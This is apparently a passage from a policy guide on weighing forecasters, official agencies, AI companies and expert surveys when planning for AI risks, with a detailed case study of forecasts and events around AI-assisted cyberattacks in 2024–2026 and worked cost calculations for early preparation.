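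A rough calculation shows how short-run results might change an estimate of long-run risk. Suppose a planner starts with 90% weight on a sceptical view that puts the risk at 0.1% and 10% on a concerned view that puts it at 20%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.1%. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists assigned the four AI results, on average, about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the superforecasters represent the sceptical view and the specialists the concerned one, and the four results count as a single piece of evidence, the weight on the concerned view rises to 22% and the combined estimate to 4.5%.

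The four results shared a cause, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent evidence. Doing so would favour the concerned view by a factor of about 65 and raise the estimate to nearly 18%. Even 4.5% may be too high, since not every specialist was worried about AI and a person can be right about test scores for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. But a planner who left the estimate at 2.1% would be assuming that the misses are no evidence of how the sceptics think.

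How much to adjust an adviser's estimate depends on the reasons behind it. The median sceptic in the collaboration already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to 100%, with nothing else changed, would raise a risk estimate of 0.12% only to about 0.13%. Misjudging a mathematics test does little to damage the credibility of an adviser whose main reason is that some people would survive almost any attack. It does much more damage if the adviser relied on AI needing several more decades to become dangerous, and that adviser should be able to explain why the estimate still holds.

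## Choosing sources for each part of a roadmap

A planner needs different advisers for different roadmap entries, because someone who can defend a low estimate of extinction risk may know very little about hacking or bookkeeping. The table shows whom to ask first for six tasks, judging by how each group's forecasts have turned out. The last column gives the error to check for with a second source.

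| Task | Ask first | Main strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a new capability | People near the frontier | They use new models before the public does | They miss problems they aren't testing for, and employees may play down harm |
| Dating it | AI specialists with scored forecasts, after drawing a trend line | They take rising test scores seriously | Broad panels tend to expect it too late, and scenario writers too early |
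| Estimating misuse | Specialists in the crime or weapon, together with people who test models | They know what stops attackers today | They underestimate how much the next model will help |
| Estimating economic effects | Economists, with current sales figures from AI companies | They know how slowly firms change | They may assume weaker AI than already exists |
| Predicting institutional response | Officials and lawyers, together with generalist forecasters | They know the procedures and how often similar bills pass | They have few scored forecasts about AI, so nobody knows their bias |
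| Judging long-run catastrophe | Sceptics and worried specialists, with their estimates listed separately | They can explain what would change their minds | Either side may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and no record shows which |

Misuse needs two kinds of adviser because, as with biological weapons, neither knows enough alone.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks: the forecasts

Cyberattacks are a good test of the table, because official bodies, companies and forecasters all published their expectations before attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026.

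Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that can draw on classified intelligence, made the most detailed forecasts. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. The NCSC expected attackers to get better at familiar techniques, such as writing convincing emails to steal passwords, and thought the least skilled criminals would gain most. It assumed that AI would make no transformative breakthrough in that time, and warned that this assumption needed regular review.

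In May 2025 the agency looked further ahead in NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It thought the most important development would probably be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It still expected more attacks of familiar kinds rather than new ones, and called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" for a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so the agency had not ruled such attacks out. It also wrote that technical surprise was likely.

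Other official sources were slower to treat the danger as real. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms. The 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

AI companies gave a different kind of warning through their tests. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' hacking risk from low to medium. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes sophisticated hacking skills in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ratings and test scores help planners notice a capability, but they don't give a date or probability for an attack.

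Forecasters made numerical forecasts of AI's hacking ability, though the median respondent to AI Digest's 2025 survey underestimated progress on the hacking test Cybench. *The future of AI*, completed in April 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes how attacks might grow. In one of its stories, people remove the safeguards from a capable model that anyone can download. Hackers then run so many copies that they overwhelm small companies and local governments, even though each copy has only shallow insight. CFG set the story between December 2027 and early 2028 but gave it no probability.

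### What happened in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software first. The company warned that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to safety. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

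Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because nobody else could evaluate the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get to test it, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field already improving rapidly. But Quinn noted that the tests couldn't show whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had helped raise the alarm, but when critics called him too alarmist, he put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

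In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. In one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done once.

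The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main improvements were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

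Warnings of attacks grew more urgent during the year. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, said that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

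Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were running software built to test companies' defences, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, but it exploited no new kinds of weakness and was noisy, so it was easy to detect. The NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

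### Who was right

Anthropic was right about the capability, at least for exploiting flaws. Its claim about finding flaws is unresolved because nobody has compared Mythos Preview with older models on the same budget. The NCSC deserves credit for naming the right area eleven months before the announcement.

Anthropic's warning came about five months before attacks rose. The two-year period in the NCSC's first forecast ended in January 2026, eight months before the marked rise, although a smaller increase may have come earlier. CFG's story was more than a year too late. The NCSC's statement about fully automated attacks is hard to score, partly because "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. The result on AISI's simulated network makes that statement look less likely to be right than it did in 2025, though attacking a simulated network is different from attacking a defended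 company.

The NCSC was the best guide to the harm, because it had expected more attacks of familiar kinds and later saw them. CFG's story also described the right mechanism, in which open models cause trouble through sheer numbers. Anthropic had warned that the consequences could be severe for economies and public safety, but the attacks that the NCSC described in November didn't require a model as capable as Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove that Anthropic exaggerated, because its partners spent those months fixing flaws that attackers might otherwise have used, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

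A hospital group that had followed only the NCSC would have started installing updates faster and removing old passwords in 2024. That was the right work, and the group would have had 32 months to do it, but it might have left its plans for automated attacks until 2027. If it had followed only AI companies, it would have had little reason to act before April 2026. It might then have spent its emergency budget searching for unknown flaws while leaving a forgotten password in place.

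A group that relied on the survey would have known that hacking scores were rising, but not how fast or which computers to fix. CFG's story could have led the group to schedule the work for 2027. The best plan would have been to take the list of repairs from the NCSC and treat Anthropic's announcement as a signal to finish them quickly.

### The MIT survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, tried to rank a whole roadmap of risks at once. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. They recruited participants through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form. Each participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

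The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections and once assuming they would add sensible, cost-effective ones. The researchers averaged the answers.

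Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 without new protections. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. Even with sensible protections, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance.

A planner should check what "catastrophic" means before using that figure. It covered, for example, events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime may already cost about $500 billion a year, so AI could cross the financial threshold if it raised that cost by just over a fifth for one year. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths. The different definitions could explain much of the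 gap between the forecasts.

The percentages are also hard to believe as a set. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The total implied by the survey is lower because the risks overlap. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under two headings, so a planner who added up the entries would count some disasters twice.

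Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasting. People worried about AI were probably more likely to take part, and each person rated the fields they had chosen to work in, which may have especially worried them. Only 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. The researchers also didn't ask which protections would work, so a high rank doesn't show where money would do the most good.

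The survey is more useful for checking that a roadmap leaves nothing out. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also breaks the results down by industry, so a hospital group can see that the experts considered health care particularly exposed to privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance on AI. The first-round answers would be the best to combine with other forecasts, because the experts gave them independently.

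### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

CFG wanted to help policymakers test their plans against very different futures. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its staff listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether powerful open models exist. They treated each factor as either true or false, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. After discarding those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, they grouped the rest into about ten stories. The published version has five scenarios with two endings each.

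About 20 outside experts commented on the drafts. CFG invited people from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct tie to the AI industry. This protected the project from commercial interests but limited its access to current knowledge from inside the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, provided some of this knowledge. Eli Lifland, who has a strong forecasting record, also took part.

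CFG's staff had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Some experts commented that a long stand-off was also plausible, so the final version includes both endings. Averaging these views would have hidden the disagreement, while including both endings lets a ministry check its plan against each.

CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it. The number of scenarios that contain an event also doesn't show how likely it is. For instance, the staff left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They thought such futures were plausible but less useful for planning. A reader might wrongly take the scenarios as a forecast that open models always lead to misuse.

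Neither CFG nor the MIT team gave more weight to people with better forecasting records. A planner could still combine their outputs by taking a list of risks from MIT and a plausible chain of events from CFG, then asking forecasters for the probability of each link.

### A procedure for combining sources

1. Gather challenges widely. Start with published lists such as MIT's, then ask people near the frontier what they have noticed recently. Ask front-line staff too, since a hospital's computer technicians know which machines nobody has updated for years. Don't remove a challenge at this stage because it sounds unlikely.
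2. Turn each challenge into questions with dates. Ask separately about the capability, the harm and the response. One question about harm might be whether the NCSC will report, by 31 December 2027, that an AI system shut down a British hospital's network with no human directing the attack. Name the person who will decide the answer if the report is unclear.
3. Ask several sources separately. Use the table to choose whom to ask first, and add at least one person from another group. Each adviser should give a probability, the main reason for it and an event that would change it, before seeing anyone else's answer.
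4. Record what each adviser stands to gain. Anthropic sells the kind of model it warns about, for example, and a security agency may get a larger budget when people fear attacks. Keep these notes beside the forecasts, so that readers can see when a forecast goes against its author's interest.
5. Combine the answers. A plain average is enough unless some advisers have long records on similar questions. Write down the highest and lowest estimates as well, with the reasons for them.
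6. Add the preparation time, and choose an early sign that will trigger action. Decide in advance who will act and what they will do.
7. Revise on a schedule. Review AI capabilities every three months and institutional questions once a year, with an extra review after a surprise such as the Mythos announcement. Keep the old forecasts so that you can score them.

The schedule matters because even a careful official forecast can go out of date before it is replaced. The NCSC published its first two assessments 16 months apart. Its next, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028 and came out in the autumn, months after Mythos Preview had changed what attackers might soon be able to do.

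### When an unlikely danger deserves early work

Ranking entries by probability alone would put many slow preparations too far down the list. Suppose a hospital group sees a 5% chance that, in three years, an AI-driven attack will shut down all its computers and cost it £300 million. A separate backup system would cost £5 million, take three years to build and prevent 60% of the loss. If the group waits for a clear warning one year before the attack, it will have time to build only part of the system, which would prevent 20% of the loss.

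| Plan | Expected spending on preparation | Expected loss from the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | £5 million | 0.05 × £120 million = £6 million | £11 million |
| Wait for the warning | 0.05 × £5 million = £0.25 million | 0.05 × £240 million = £12 million | £12.25 million |
| Never prepare | £0 | 0.05 × £300 million = £15 million | £15 million |

Starting now is cheapest, even though there is a 95% chance that the attack never comes, because the system takes three years to build. If the group could build it within a year, it could safely wait for the warning, and its expected total cost would fall to 0.05 × (£5 million + £120 million), or £6.25 million. When two dangers are equally likely and equally costly, preparation time alone can therefore determine whether to start work now or wait.

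By the same sums, starting now is better than waiting if the chance of the attack is above 4%, so the forecast only has to be precise enough to show whether it is. If the group's advisers say 5%, 20% and 60%, it can start without settling their disagreement. If they say 1%, 3% and 10%, it needs to look harder at their reasons, or begin with a cheap step that saves time later, such as designing the system and getting permission to build it.

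This example favors waiting by assuming that a clear warning always comes a year ahead and is never false. It also leaves out the backup system's other benefits, such as helping after an ordinary power failure. Preparations useful in several futures are easier to justify when the probabilities are uncertain.

### What it costs to trust one source too much

A planner who trusts AI companies too much risks false alarms and a loss of legitimacy. If a hospital group cancels operations to carry out emergency repairs and no attack follows, its staff may ignore the next warning. Anthropic announced a danger that outsiders couldn't fully check, and at the same time published prices for the model that could help defend against it. A minister who passed a strict law on that evidence alone would struggle to answer the charge that the company had used the law to create a market for its own product. Independent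 tests such as AISI's are valuable partly because a minister can cite them to people who distrust the company.

Relying too much on official bodies usually means acting late. It can also make officials overconfident, because a word like "unlikely" sounds safer from a government agency than from a stranger. If a ministry repeats an agency's reassurance and a serious attack follows, the public may stop believing both. The ministry and the agency can reduce that risk by publishing the probability and the assumptions behind it, as the NCSC did in 2024 when it said its forecast depended on no breakthrough in AI.

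Forecasters answer the questions they are given, so relying on them can lead a planner to prepare for the wrong thing. A ministry might follow an accurate forecast of AI hacking scores for a year without asking whether hospitals had installed their security updates. Forecasters also have little public standing. If a service is cut to pay for new defences, voters will want a better explanation than the median forecast of an anonymous panel, so officials need to be able to defend the reasoning behind it.

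False alarms are unavoidable for anyone who prepares for unlikely events. If a government prepares for ten independent dangers that each have a 20% chance, it should expect about eight of them never to happen. It can protect its credibility by publishing each probability beforehand, along with the cost of preparing and the size of the loss if the danger occurs. Critics can then judge whether the preparation was worth the money given what was known at the time, and eventually check whether the forecasts were well calibrated.
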